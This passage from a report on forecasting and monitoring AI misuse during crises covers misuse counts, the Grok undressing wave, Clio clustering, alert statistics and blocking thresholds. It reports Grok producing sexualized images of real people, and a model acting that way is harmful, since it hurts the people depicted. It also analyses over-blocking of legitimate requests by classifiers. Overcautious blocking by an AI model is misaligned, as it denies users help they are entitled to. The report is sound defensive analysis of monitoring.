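The offset may remove only a small part of a rise, as OpenAI's child-safety reports show. The company must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse. It sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024, according to TechStory, and OpenAI counted 75,027 in the first half of 2025, 79 times as many. ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly quadrupled, so reports per weekly user rose about 20-fold. OpenAI explained that it had also added features for uploading images and invested in reviewing more reports. Some of the remaining increase may be a real rise in misuse, but the totals can't show how much.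 Growth then slowed to 69% over the following year, with 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

Industry totals can mislead even more. NCMEC's AI-related reports rose 22-fold, from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. But *The Work Never Stops* (NCMEC, 2026) attributes 1.1 million of the 2025 reports to Amazon, and without them the rise is about sixfold. Amazon had been scanning data for training its models, and a spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said the company deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold with many false positives. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, wrote that none of the 380,000 reports Amazon sent in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material. A forecaster who treated the 22-fold rise as a trend in AI misuse would mostly be extrapolating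 from one company's scanning.

Smaller changes in detection also matter. In Fontana and colleagues' data, an AI model flagged 2,643 conversations and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them. If a deployer normally counted confirmed cases but switched to raw flags during a storm because its reviewers were busy, it would record a rate ratio of 1.7 even if misuse had not changed. The simplest remedy is to log the date of every change in rules, classifiers or review, and give each change its own term in the statistical model.

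Smaller companies without good logs may not be able to rely on public databases of AI incidents, which draw largely on press reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared one such database's monthly counts of self-driving car incidents with official counts from California, where companies must report every collision. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. Chatbot misuse is harder for reporters to see than a car crash, so press-based counts of it may well be even less reliable.

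Events sometimes overlap, as when Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit Florida within two weeks of each other in 2024, shortly before a presidential election. If events always fall in the same weeks, no model can divide the extra misuse among them from timing alone. The deployer can estimate one combined effect or sort the misuse by type, attributing fake aid forms to the storms and false polling dates to the election.

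As with the election dates, a cause is easy to find after a spike. Thirty randomly scattered events a year, each with a two-week window, would cover about 70% of days, so a spike with no cause would usually fall inside one of those windows. Such spikes do happen. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compared several systems that record DDoS attacks and found short peaks of at least three times the usual count, but at different times in different systems.

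Abraham and colleagues may have made this mistake themselves. Their model found a lasting rise in press-reported deepfake incidents from March 2022, which they link to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But both tools appear to have come out in 2023, so something else must have started the rise. The rise itself could still be real, since it held up under several checks on the model's settings.

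### New features as triggers

A new product feature can cause a surge without an outside event, so the calendar should list launches as well as storms and elections. The best-documented example began in the last days of 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs others had posted. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days to December 30 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The article estimates that at least 41% of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized pictures of women.

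That is a 14-fold rise in images. The rate ratio is unknown because the figures don't include a sexualized share for the earlier period. If that share was 10%, the rate ratio was about 4. If it was already 41%, the rate ratio was 1 and the whole increase came from greater use. The number of sexualized images certainly rose, because the later 1.8 million is nearly six times the earlier total of 311,762 images of all kinds. Attempts may have grown less than these output counts did, since Fortune (2026) reported that Grok had apparently begun granting many requests to alter other people's pictures.

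The sources disagree about when the feature arrived. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), an Australian university newsletter, dates the announcement to December 24, while The Independent says users got the feature on December 29. According to Conger and colleagues, interest surged on December 31, when Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. A model that dated the event from the announcement would count a week of much lower use as part of the surge and underestimate the event's effect. The timing suggests that Musk's post triggered the surge and the feature made it possible. New Year's Eve may also have contributed, but a single case isn't enough to separate the three effects.

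X restricted image creation to paying users around January 8 and announced limits on editing images of real people a week later. The number of images fell substantially, but misuse continued. Between February 19 and March 27, Fontana and colleagues found sexualized images of real people in about 3% of the conversations where Grok made an image. The daily share was mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%, and no single burst accounted for the total. The 3% is not comparable to the 41% from Conger and colleagues, who counted any sexualized picture of a woman, while the later study required an explicit request to sexualize a real person.

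The 3% also depends on counting only the conversations in which Grok made images, about 51,000 of the 2 million in the full sample. The same 1,526 cases are less than 0.1% of all conversations. For image misuse, the number of images is a better offset than the number of conversations, because a deployer that divided by all conversations would record a surge whenever a new feature made images more popular, even if the share of images that were abusive stayed the same.

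Rivals' launches belong on the calendar too, since users move between companies, and so do withdrawals such as the closure of Sora.

### Testing the forecast

A deployer should write a dated forecast before each event begins. The forecast should include the time window, the types of misuse, the languages, the expected rate ratio with its interval, and the version of the classifier that will be used to count misuse. For attacks and earthquakes, the deployer can write a conditional forecast in advance, such as what it expects in the week after any attack that kills ten or more people. Staff should then score every event on the calendar, including those with no surge. If they score only the events people remember, the average ratio will be too high.

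The forecast also has to be more accurate than a simpler one that ignores events and always predicts a rate ratio of 1. If the deployer predicts each of the five invented storms from the geometric mean of the other four, its predictions are off by a factor of 1.30 on average, compared with 1.35 for the forecast that ignores storms. The storm forecast does better for three storms and worse for two. With that much variation, the deployer would need about 13 storms to have an 80% chance of showing that the average ratio differs from 1, and its models and users would have changed several times by then. Pooling hurricanes with floods and wildfires would produce an answer sooner, but the deployer would have to assume that they attract similar misuse.

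Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend a control group that the event should not affect, which helps separate the event's effect from that of other things happening at the same time. Users in another region make a poor control here, because someone writing fake appeals for a Florida hurricane could be anywhere. A kind of misuse that the storm shouldn't change, such as sexualized image edits, works better. If those edits also rise, the cause is probably a new feature, a detection change or a shift in who is using the product.

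Each column of the calendar needs its own score, because some are much easier to forecast than others. Themes are easy because they recur, as copied charity websites have since Katrina. Season and language are even easier, since Atlantic hurricanes mostly occur between June and November and a French election brings misuse in French. The type of misuse in the Grok wave was predictable too. According to Digital Camera World, an investigation in May 2025, seven months before the wave, had shown Grok answering requests such as "remove her clothes" with public images.

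Even knowing all that, X could not have predicted that it would see 14 times as many images, or that the rise would begin on December 31. Volume and exact timing depend on things like a celebrity's post or, as in Microsoft's COVID-19 data, the day a story reaches the national news. A deployer can collect Spanish examples of fake aid forms in April, test its classifiers on them in May, and then use live alerts to find out which week of the hurricane season the classifiers are needed.

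## Monitoring use more closely while an event lasts

In crisis-keyed monitoring, a deployer watches certain uses more closely from the start of an event. Before the event, staff choose which signals to follow and estimate the expected level of each. When a signal rises far enough above that level, they read a sample of the conversations behind it and act on any misuse they find. The extra monitoring ends after the event, on a date they set in advance.

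Health officials in Tokyo followed much the same procedure for the 2020 Olympics and Paralympics, held in 2021. Local health centers verified outbreak reports, the city government closed each day's data at 3 p.m., and officials reviewed the summary in a daily web conference, according to *Multisource surveillance conducted by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government*. The monitoring ran from July 1 to September 12, a week past the end of the Paralympics. *Enhanced event-based surveillance for imported diseases* reports that a separate effort to detect diseases visitors might bring from abroad logged 140 events in four weeks. Japan's existing system supplied 17 of them, and two added sources supplied the rest. None met the criteria for high risk. Deployers should probably also expect many more reports to review during an event, few of which will require action.

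*From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol*, a history of health surveillance in England, distinguishes predictable "events", such as mass gatherings, from unexpected "incidents". A deployer can schedule closer monitoring for an election in advance. Because an attack is unexpected, the deployer needs a written trigger for closer monitoring, such as ten or more deaths, and someone on duty, including at weekends, with the authority to start it.

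### Choosing the signals

Classifiers flag misuse fastest, often within minutes, but they also flag legitimate users. Clustering similar conversations takes longer but can find misuse that nobody wrote a classifier for.

Once investigators have found part of an operation, they can use linked accounts to see how large it is. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a man in rural Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to produce fake news for supporters of the Awami League, a party that had lost power. It also describes a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. The sites looked independent, but investigators traced them to a single Claude account through their shared hosting. The sites had also published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. OpenAI used similar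 clues to connect fake X accounts to the Tech and Tariffs campaign, after noticing that accounts with few or no followers, all created in late 2025, had quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours.

Outside reports arrive later, usually after content is circulating, but they are more likely to concern real misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 account describes nine influence operations. Anthropic learned of two through tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI, which had seen a banned Kenyan operator return. It found the other seven through its own detection and investigations. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so the split may not hold for everything it finds.

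New web addresses that name the event are very easy to count, and counting them involves no user data. But honest sites inflate the count, as they did after Katrina, and many dishonest sites never mention an event. The French agency registered its addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025. That timing was a strong clue, but a search for the name of an election or a war would have missed sites posing as ordinary local newspapers.

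The entries in this table are rough judgments.

| Signal | When it responds | Main weakness | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | Minutes | Legitimate users also set it off | Low until staff read the flags |
| Clusters of similar conversations | Hours to days | Misses rare cases | Moderate, since software summarizes many innocent conversations |
| Linked accounts | Days to months | Needs a first suspect | High for the accounts concerned |
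| Reports from platforms and officials | Usually after publication | Depends on who else is looking | Low |
| New web addresses naming the event | Days before the event to weeks after | Counts honest sites, misses disguised ones | None |

No single signal would have been enough to uncover the operations that companies have exposed. OpenAI's inquiry into the International Burke Institute, a fake think tank, began with some AI-made social media posts, which led investigators to the institute's website.

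### Finding patterns with Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's clustering tool, which is the best-documented one. An AI model first summarizes each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for. A second program converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for summaries that have similar meanings, and an algorithm called k-means uses these lists to group the summaries. Another model then gives each group a title and a short description. Analysts see a map of the groups, which they can color by size, growth rate or classifier score.

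In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, a deployer could analyze a million conversations a day for under $500 a day.

Anthropic used Clio in the months before the 2024 US election. Claude picked out conversations about US politics, voting and democratic participation, Clio grouped them, and staff checked the groups for anything suspicious. Most groups were harmless, such as explanations of how the US political system works. Staff ran Clio again on the doubtful groups, read a limited number of conversations, and removed some accounts. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited. The monitoring found violations, but few of them resembled the deception that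 people had feared.

Clio is better suited to finding repetitive misuse during an event than one-off misuse. It found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, where no single conversation broke the rules but the repetition across accounts was obvious. It should do equally well with someone who orders fake grassroots posts in batches of 50, as the Kenyan operator did. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't identify rare behavior, so it would be of little use against one person making one convincing fake of a bombing. They also warn that the summarizing model may misinterpret recent news, which is a particular problem in the first hours of a crisis.

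The software is fast, but preparing to use it well can take weeks. Analysts write a question for the model to answer about each conversation, and a poorly worded question puts conversations in misleading categories. Anthropic (2026), which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, reports that its researchers refine their questions many times over several weeks, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody reads the underlying conversations. A team looking for fake relief funds won't have those weeks once a hurricane hits, so it could write its question in spring and test it on the previous season's conversations, if it still has them.

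### Setting the expected level and the alert

Staff need a rule for deciding when a count is high enough to deserve attention. Disease surveillance has used such rules for decades. The Farrington method, which dates from 1996, fits a trend to past weekly case counts and assumes that the variance is a multiple of the mean, to allow for clustering. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* sets out the original version. England's health agency now uses a more flexible one that draws on five years of data, allows for seasons, and gives less weight to past outbreaks so that they don't raise the expected level. It calculates a score each week:

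score = (observed − expected) / (alert level − expected)

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. The agency sets the alert level so that an ordinary week should exceed it only 0.5% of the time.

Five years of weekly data were of little use against COVID-19, so the agency built a daily version of its algorithm. Simms, Charlett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system*, explain that it used a six-week baseline, from 56 to 15 days earlier. The two-week gap kept a new outbreak from raising its own baseline. The model had terms for trend, day of the week and, at first, the number of tests, and it closely resembles the forecast model described earlier. The shorter baseline also suits fast-changing AI companies better.

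Here is how the rule might work for a deployer, with invented numbers. It expects 40 flags a day for fake relief appeals. The flags cluster, so their variance is the mean plus the mean squared over 20:

40 + 40²/20 = 120

The standard deviation is the square root of 120, or about 11, so an alert set three standard deviations above the mean is at about 73. If the flags follow a negative binomial distribution, an ordinary day will reach that level by chance about 0.5% of the time, or twice a year. A deployer that ignored the clustering would use a variance of 40, set the alert at 59, and get about 20 false alarms a year.

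If a storm doubles use, and misuse and mistaken flags both grow in proportion, the deployer should expect 80 flags, with a variance of 80 + 80²/20 = 400 and a standard deviation of 20. The alert level rises to 140. On the second day of the storm, the classifier produces 95 flags. That count scores 1.7 against the old alert level, which looks like a serious alarm, but only 0.25 against the new one, which is not unusual.

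Adjusting for growth can also go wrong, as the English agency discovered in March 2021. Schoolchildren began regular rapid testing, and testing in England rose sharply. Most of the new tests were negative, so the share of positive tests fell. About a week later testing dropped back, the share rose, and the system rated more areas red, although cases had hardly changed in many of them. The agency removed the adjustment and went back to plain case counts.

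An AI company could make the same mistake if all the extra users during a storm were asking about school closures and almost never misused the product. The expected number of flags would still be close to 40, so 95 flags would mean that misuse may have more than doubled, but the company would miss this if it used the adjusted alert level of 140. Calculating both alert levels is a sensible precaution. A count above 140 is a cause for alarm whoever the new users are, and a count below 73 is not. If the count falls between the two levels, someone has to find out who the new users are.

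### Slow rises and many series

The daily rule is poor at catching small increases that last. If flags rose from 40 to 55 a day and stayed there while use was flat, the daily count would pass 73 only about one day in nine. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, catches such an increase sooner by adding up the daily excesses. Each day, staff calculate how many standard deviations the count is above the mean, subtract a small allowance, and add the result to a running total that never goes below zero. With an allowance of 0.5, a day with 55 flags adds about 0.87, so five such days in a row would trigger an alert set at 4.

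The CDC developed three simple related methods, called C1, C2 and C3, for places with little historical data. In the weekly version that *FluBreaks* tested on Google search data about flu, C1 compares the current week with the four before it. C2 leaves a one-week gap between the baseline and the current week, and C3 combines C2 scores from three weeks. According to *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, the usual cut-off corresponds to three standard deviations above the baseline mean, as in the example above.

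The choice of method seems to matter less than setting the expected level properly. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared seven of these methods at equal false-alarm rates and found no significant difference in how quickly they signaled the outbreaks they detected. The methods differed only when the comparison also penalized missed outbreaks. *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting* found that CUSUM versions with a trend term did better than other versions, particularly on data with trends and seasons. AI use has been growing for years, so a deployer should include a trend term.

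False alarms add up when a deployer monitors many series. Thirty combinations of language and misuse type, each with two false alarms a year, would produce more than one a week. The English agency monitored 316 local areas and simplified the results with traffic-light ratings. An area was red if cases passed the alert level on at least two of the last 14 days, or were above the expected level on at least 12 of them. One day over the alert level, or 10 days above the expected level, made it amber. Amber is weak evidence, because if each day independently had an even chance of being above the expected level, at least 10 of 14 days would be above it about 9% of the time.

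Simms and colleagues could not say how often their system caught real outbreaks, because nobody knew exactly when and where those had occurred. A deployer has the same problem with misuse, but it can learn a little more by having staff submit realistic test requests and counting how many trigger an alert.

### Who else is asking

*Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* notes that health surveillance counts depend on both how many people are ill and how many seek care. Similarly, counts of flagged conversations can rise during an event even if misuse does not, because the event gives many honest people a reason to discuss scams, propaganda and violence with a chatbot.

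Chatbot users checking suspicious messages may outnumber those running scams. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. At that ratio, one in four scam-related conversations would belong to a scammer. The imbalance could be larger after a hurricane, since one fake aid message can reach thousands of people, and many of them may paste it into a chatbot to ask whether it is real. The pasted text is identical to what the scammer wrote, so a classifier based only on wording will flag both the scammer and the people checking the message.

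Election-related use of Claude rose from under 0.5% of all use to just over 1% before the 2024 US vote, according to Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024). In about two-thirds of these conversations, people asked Claude to analyze or explain politics, policies or current events. Anthropic took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide that year, including warnings. It gave no monthly breakdown, so readers can't tell whether violations rose along with election use.

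Journalists and fact-checkers ask about false claims in order to report on them. Aid workers translate appeals for money into several languages. Survivors fill in applications for disaster aid with their names, addresses and Social Security numbers. These applications contain even more personal information than résumés, and Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, possibly because of the personal information in it.

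### Reading a sample and acting on it

Because of these honest users, a person should review the flags before the deployer acts. Staff in English health surveillance also assess an unusual rise before they alert anyone, according to *Syndromic surveillance*. Suppose that reviewers at the invented deployer normally confirm 10 of the 40 daily flags as misuse. On the day with 95 flags, they might confirm 24. Misuse would then have risen 2.4-fold while use doubled, a rate ratio of 1.2. If they confirm only 11, misuse has barely changed, and nearly all the extra flags come from people doing nothing wrong.

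Reviewers often can't tell from a single request whether someone is misusing the model. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, and says it looks at patterns of behavior instead of isolated exchanges. Someone who pastes in one message and asks whether it is genuine is probably a potential victim, but someone who asks for 50 versions of it, each in the voice of a different flood survivor, probably isn't. A charity testing several versions of a real appeal falls between these cases, and a reviewer may have to check whether the charity exists.

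The sample should include some conversations about the event that the classifier did not flag. When Anthropic compared Clio's groups with its classifiers' results, it found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A classifier might miss a new kind of relief scam in the same way, and reviewers would not find it by reading more flagged conversations.

Once staff have confirmed misuse, they can ban the accounts, search for linked ones, add the new examples to the classifier, and pass web addresses and account names to other companies. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban users for appearing in a Clio group, because some may be innocent. Whether to block more requests from all users is a separate decision.

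### Misuse that leaves no trace in the logs

A deployer sees only the part of an operation that uses its own product. Anthropic says it can sometimes catch a campaign while people are still planning it, which social media companies rarely can, but that it can't see the content once the campaign goes live. The man in Bangladesh had Claude write at least 1,500 image descriptions, probably for another company's image generator, since Claude could not make pictures. That company may have seen only harmless-looking pictures. OpenAI found a Russian operation using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models.

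Companies cannot monitor how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. When ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi, the campaign's operators could have turned to these models instead. A week in which a deployer's logs show little misuse could therefore mean that misuse is low, or that people have switched to other models after being refused.

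As a partial remedy, a deployer could start from public material, such as the 110 or so Iran war fakes that The New York Times collected, and check what share of it matches its own outputs. Exact matches are possible with text, as when Anthropic found a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that was identical to something Claude had written. But the deployer has to keep its outputs, or at least digital fingerprints of them, long enough to compare, which conflicts with deleting users' data quickly.

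### The privacy objection

Closer monitoring singles people out for the topics they discuss. To watch for election misuse, Anthropic selected conversations about politics and voting, and most of the people in them were just learning how government works. During a disaster, the conversations would come from people who have lost homes or relatives and are sharing details they would not want a stranger to read. Some users may stop asking political questions if they think a company is monitoring those conversations more closely.

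In the invented example, staff who read all 95 flagged conversations a day would see 71 legitimate ones, or about 1,000 over two weeks. Reading a random 30 a day would reduce that to around 315. Staff could only roughly estimate the share of real misuse from one day's sample, but after a week they could use the 210 conversations to estimate it to within about 6 percentage points.

Defenders of this monitoring reply that software can do most of it without anyone reading anything. The research version of Clio leaves private details out of its summaries, drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and uses a model to remove any group description that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says the system extracts only general patterns.

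That assurance covers research and aggregate analysis but not safety monitoring. For safety runs, Tamkin and colleagues explain, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and staff can trace results to individual accounts, which they must do to ban anyone. Privacy then depends mainly on limiting access to a small number of authorized staff, and outsiders have to take that limit on trust. Clio also can't sort conversations by location. This protects privacy, but it is a drawback in a hurricane, when staff might want to look only at conversations from the affected coast.

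Even the research version of Clio may leak personal information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy with invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, sex and one symptom, and who could add their own conversations, recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The success rate fell as the total number of conversations grew. Anthropic acknowledged the risk, questioned how practical the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. An outside audit of data that Anthropic shared with researchers failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that it did not cover attackers who plant conversations.

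The attacker needs to see the group descriptions, so the risk is greatest when a company publishes them or shares them with outsiders. A deployer that keeps its crisis monitoring internal avoids most of that risk, and could publish plain counts afterwards.

The aggregate approach addresses the fear that staff will read everyone's messages well, but it addresses the complaint about singling out political users less well, because someone has to select the conversations before the software can group them. Selecting by behavior would help, since a search for accounts that produce dozens of near-identical posts in different voices would catch the Kenyan operator but not a student comparing party manifestos.

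### Standing down

An end date is the easiest safeguard for outsiders to check, but companies seem reluctant to offer one. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers and an investigations team that work all year, plus additional monitoring against election abuse, which the company promises to continue "throughout this election cycle and beyond". There is good reason to monitor all year, since the Kenyan operator was already preparing posts about an election due in 2027. But the need to always watch for coordinated abuse doesn't justify permanently reading more political conversations.

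The deployer could schedule the closer monitoring to end two weeks after the polls close or the storm passes, and require someone outside the monitoring team to approve any extension. A fixed date is safer than waiting for misuse to return to its old level, as the COVID-19 fraud figures showed. If flags are still high on the end date, the deployer should return to its year-round system and set a new expected level of flags.

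In a long event, alerts eventually stop even if misuse hasn't fallen, because the surge becomes part of the baseline used to set the expected level. With the English agency's daily baseline, days from the event begin to enter the calculation in the third week, and after eight weeks the baseline contains no other days. Staff can prevent this by freezing the baseline at its level before the event.

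When the monitoring ends, the deployer should delete the conversations that reviewers cleared and keep those it needs as evidence of confirmed misuse. It can keep the daily counts indefinitely, since they contain no text from conversations and it will need them for the next forecast.

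## Whether to change blocking thresholds during a crisis

A crisis brings many more legitimate requests as well as more misuse. If legitimate requests grow faster, the deployer should usually raise the blocking threshold, even though the obvious reaction to more misuse is to lower it so that the classifier blocks more requests. Meta lowered the threshold on its social networks after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023.

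### The rule for blocking

Suppose a request has a probability *p* of being misuse. If the deployer blocks it, there is a chance of 1 − *p* that it has turned away a legitimate user, at a cost *F*. If the deployer allows it, there is a chance *p* that it has missed misuse, at a cost *M*. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

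The threshold is therefore the harm from a false positive divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from a miss. Only the ratio of the two harms matters. If a miss does four times as much harm as a false positive, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20, so the deployer should block some requests that are probably legitimate. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version that also counts the harms and benefits of correct decisions.

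Elkan considers a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs it $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and approving a genuine one earns it 2% of the amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A deployer likewise needs a separate threshold for each type of misuse, since a song urging people to hunt down a minority could do far more harm than a fake parcel notice.

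The rule works only if scores are accurate probabilities, so that one in five requests scored 0.20 is misuse. Many classifiers don't meet this condition. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all six overconfident. Adjusting each model's scores with a single correction factor made the error in its probabilities 2.8 to 6 times smaller. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best at separating safe from unsafe content but gave less reliable probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that scores need to be accurate only near the threshold. If the threshold is 0.20, a request scored 0.9 is blocked even if its true probability of misuse is 0.7.

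### How a new base rate changes every score

In this invented example, a deployer normally handles 1,000,000 requests a week on a topic such as fundraising, and 1,000 of them are misuse, so the odds of misuse are 1 to 999. A miss is four times as harmful as a false positive, so the blocking threshold is 0.20. The classifier's scores are accurate under these conditions.

If a disaster then raises misuse fivefold to 5,000 requests and legitimate use tenfold to 9,990,000, the odds of misuse become 1 to 1,998. The base rate has about halved even though misuse has increased.

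By Bayes' rule, the odds behind every individual score halve too:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the same correction in terms of probabilities, and Elkan proved an equivalent formula. A score of 0.20 used to mean odds of 1 to 4 but now means 1 to 8, or a probability of 11%, which is too low to justify blocking. The requests that now have a 20% chance of being misuse had old odds of 1 to 2, or a score of 0.33, so the deployer should raise the threshold from 0.20 to about 0.33.

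If the crisis also makes each miss twice as costly, the deployer should block at a probability of 1/(1 + 8), or 11%. A score of 0.20 now means exactly that, so the threshold returns to where it started. Base rates and costs are interchangeable in this way, as Ling and Sheng (2008) explain in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. One formula covers both:

threshold odds = (*F* / *M*) × (growth in legitimate use / growth in misuse)

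In the example, that is 1/4 × 10/5, or odds of 1 to 2.

False positives can also do more harm during a crisis. A flood survivor who can't get help with an aid application may go without money for food, while the same refusal in a quiet month would be a nuisance. If the harm from a missed scam and the harm from a false positive both double, the threshold stays at 0.33. A deployer that considers only how much worse the scams have become will set its threshold too low.

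When misuse is rare, the growth term is almost exactly 1 divided by the rate ratio, so a deployer can convert a forecast of that ratio into a threshold. The forecast from five invented storms had a central estimate of 1.29, which gives a threshold of 0.16. But its 95% interval ran from about 0.5 to 3.2, which gives thresholds from 0.33 down to 0.07. Because the forecast is so uncertain, it is a poor reason to raise or lower the threshold before the storm arrives.

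### Counting the wrongful blocks

The next table uses invented error rates to compare three classifier settings during the crisis. The weighted total counts each miss as four false positives.

| Setting | Misuse caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 0 | 0 | – | 20,000 |
| High threshold: catches 60%, 0.05% false positives | 3,000 | 4,995 | 38% | 12,995 |
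| Current threshold: catches 90%, 0.5% false positives | 4,500 | 49,950 | 8% | 51,950 |
| Low threshold: catches 95%, 2% false positives | 4,750 | 199,800 | 2% | 200,800 |

Moving from the current threshold to the low one would catch 250 more attempts and block 149,850 more legitimate requests, or about 600 for each additional attempt caught. That would be worthwhile only if missing an attempt did at least 600 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate request.

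The current setting is also too strict. If the deployer blocked only requests with at least a 20% chance of being misuse, at least 20% of its blocks would be correct. Only 8% are, so the setting can't correspond to a true probability of 20%, even if the software displays that number. Judged by the harm the deployer itself assigns to each kind of error, the setting does more damage than not blocking at all. It was already too strict before the crisis, when it caught 900 attempts and wrongly blocked 4,995 requests, so that only 15% of its blocks were correct. The crisis doubled the number of wrongful blocks per catch, from about 5.6 to 11.1.

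Any deployer can check this by having staff review a random sample of blocked requests. If precision is below the intended threshold, the deployer is blocking too much.

Among the real models that Hu compared, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest combined penalty for misses and false alarms when no more than 5% of content was harmful. It missed 54% of harmful content but raised relatively few false alarms. Increasing the penalty for misses favored models that missed less.

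### When to lower the threshold

The deployer should lower the threshold if misuse grows faster than legitimate use. If misuse had risen tenfold and legitimate use fivefold, the formula would give odds of 1/4 × 5/10, or 1 to 8, and a threshold of 0.11. The storm day at the start of the report had a rate ratio of 1.5, which would justify a smaller change, from 0.20 to 0.14.

Misuse is most likely to grow faster than legitimate use in narrow categories. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for 50 messages giving the wrong polling date, so a rise in such requests before an election is probably almost all misuse. Lowering the blocking threshold for those requests makes sense, but lowering it for every request that mentions the election would mostly block voters with ordinary questions.

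Severe and irreversible harm is the other reason. If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a false positive, the threshold is 0.001, and the deployer should accept hundreds of wrongful blocks to stop one attempt. Anthropic makes this kind of choice for its Claude Fable models, which it says people could misuse to create bioweapons or carry out large-scale cyberattacks. It calls the safeguards "intentionally broad" in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

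A deployer can relax a strict setting when its classifier improves. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed the safeguards two months after releasing the model, and that in its tests the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Interventions had been a major complaint among developers, and one company's founder told Axios they were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

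The loss assigned to a miss should include only the harm that blocking would have prevented. Elkan makes the general point that all losses must be measured from the same baseline. Someone refused a fake donation appeal can often get one from an open-weight model within minutes, so a block may prevent only a small part of the harm. But refusing dangerous help that only the most capable models can give may stop the attempt altogether. Severe harm therefore justifies a lower threshold only to the extent that blocking would prevent it.

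### Finding the new base rate

All of this assumes that the deployer knows how much misuse and legitimate use have grown, which it won't on the first day of a crisis. Saerens and colleagues show how to estimate the base rate without labeled examples. The deployer corrects every score using the old base rate, then averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate. It corrects the original scores with that estimate, averages them again, and repeats until the estimate settles.

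In one test, a classifier trained on equal numbers of two classes was applied to data in which one class made up only 10%. The method estimated that class's share at 14.7%. Using this estimate raised the share of correct decisions from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true rate. But an error of a few percentage points would make the method useless for misuse that makes up 0.05% of requests. A deployer has far more data than the 1,000 cases in each of those tests, which would reduce random error but wouldn't correct slightly inaccurate classifier scores.

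A simpler method, estimating the base rate from the number of flags, has the same weakness. In the crisis example, the classifier flags 54,450 of 9,995,000 requests, or 0.545%. If the deployer knows that the classifier catches 90% of misuse and flags 0.5% of legitimate requests, it can correctly calculate a base rate of 0.05%. But if the crisis has also made legitimate requests look slightly more suspicious, raising the false positive rate to 0.55%, a deployer that still assumes 0.5% will calculate a base rate of 0.106%. It would conclude that the base rate had risen slightly when it had actually halved, and would move the threshold the wrong way.

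Labeled examples are safer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites research in which as few as 50 labeled examples restored most of the accuracy that probabilities had lost after conditions changed. But in the guide's own moderation example, 35% of the content is unsafe. If only 0.05% of requests are misuse, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly contain none.

Reviewers should instead label requests that scored close to the threshold. If they read 200 requests with scores around 0.20, they can tell fairly reliably whether 20% or only 11% are misuse. This check also works regardless of why a score's meaning has changed.

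### Whether scores keep their meaning

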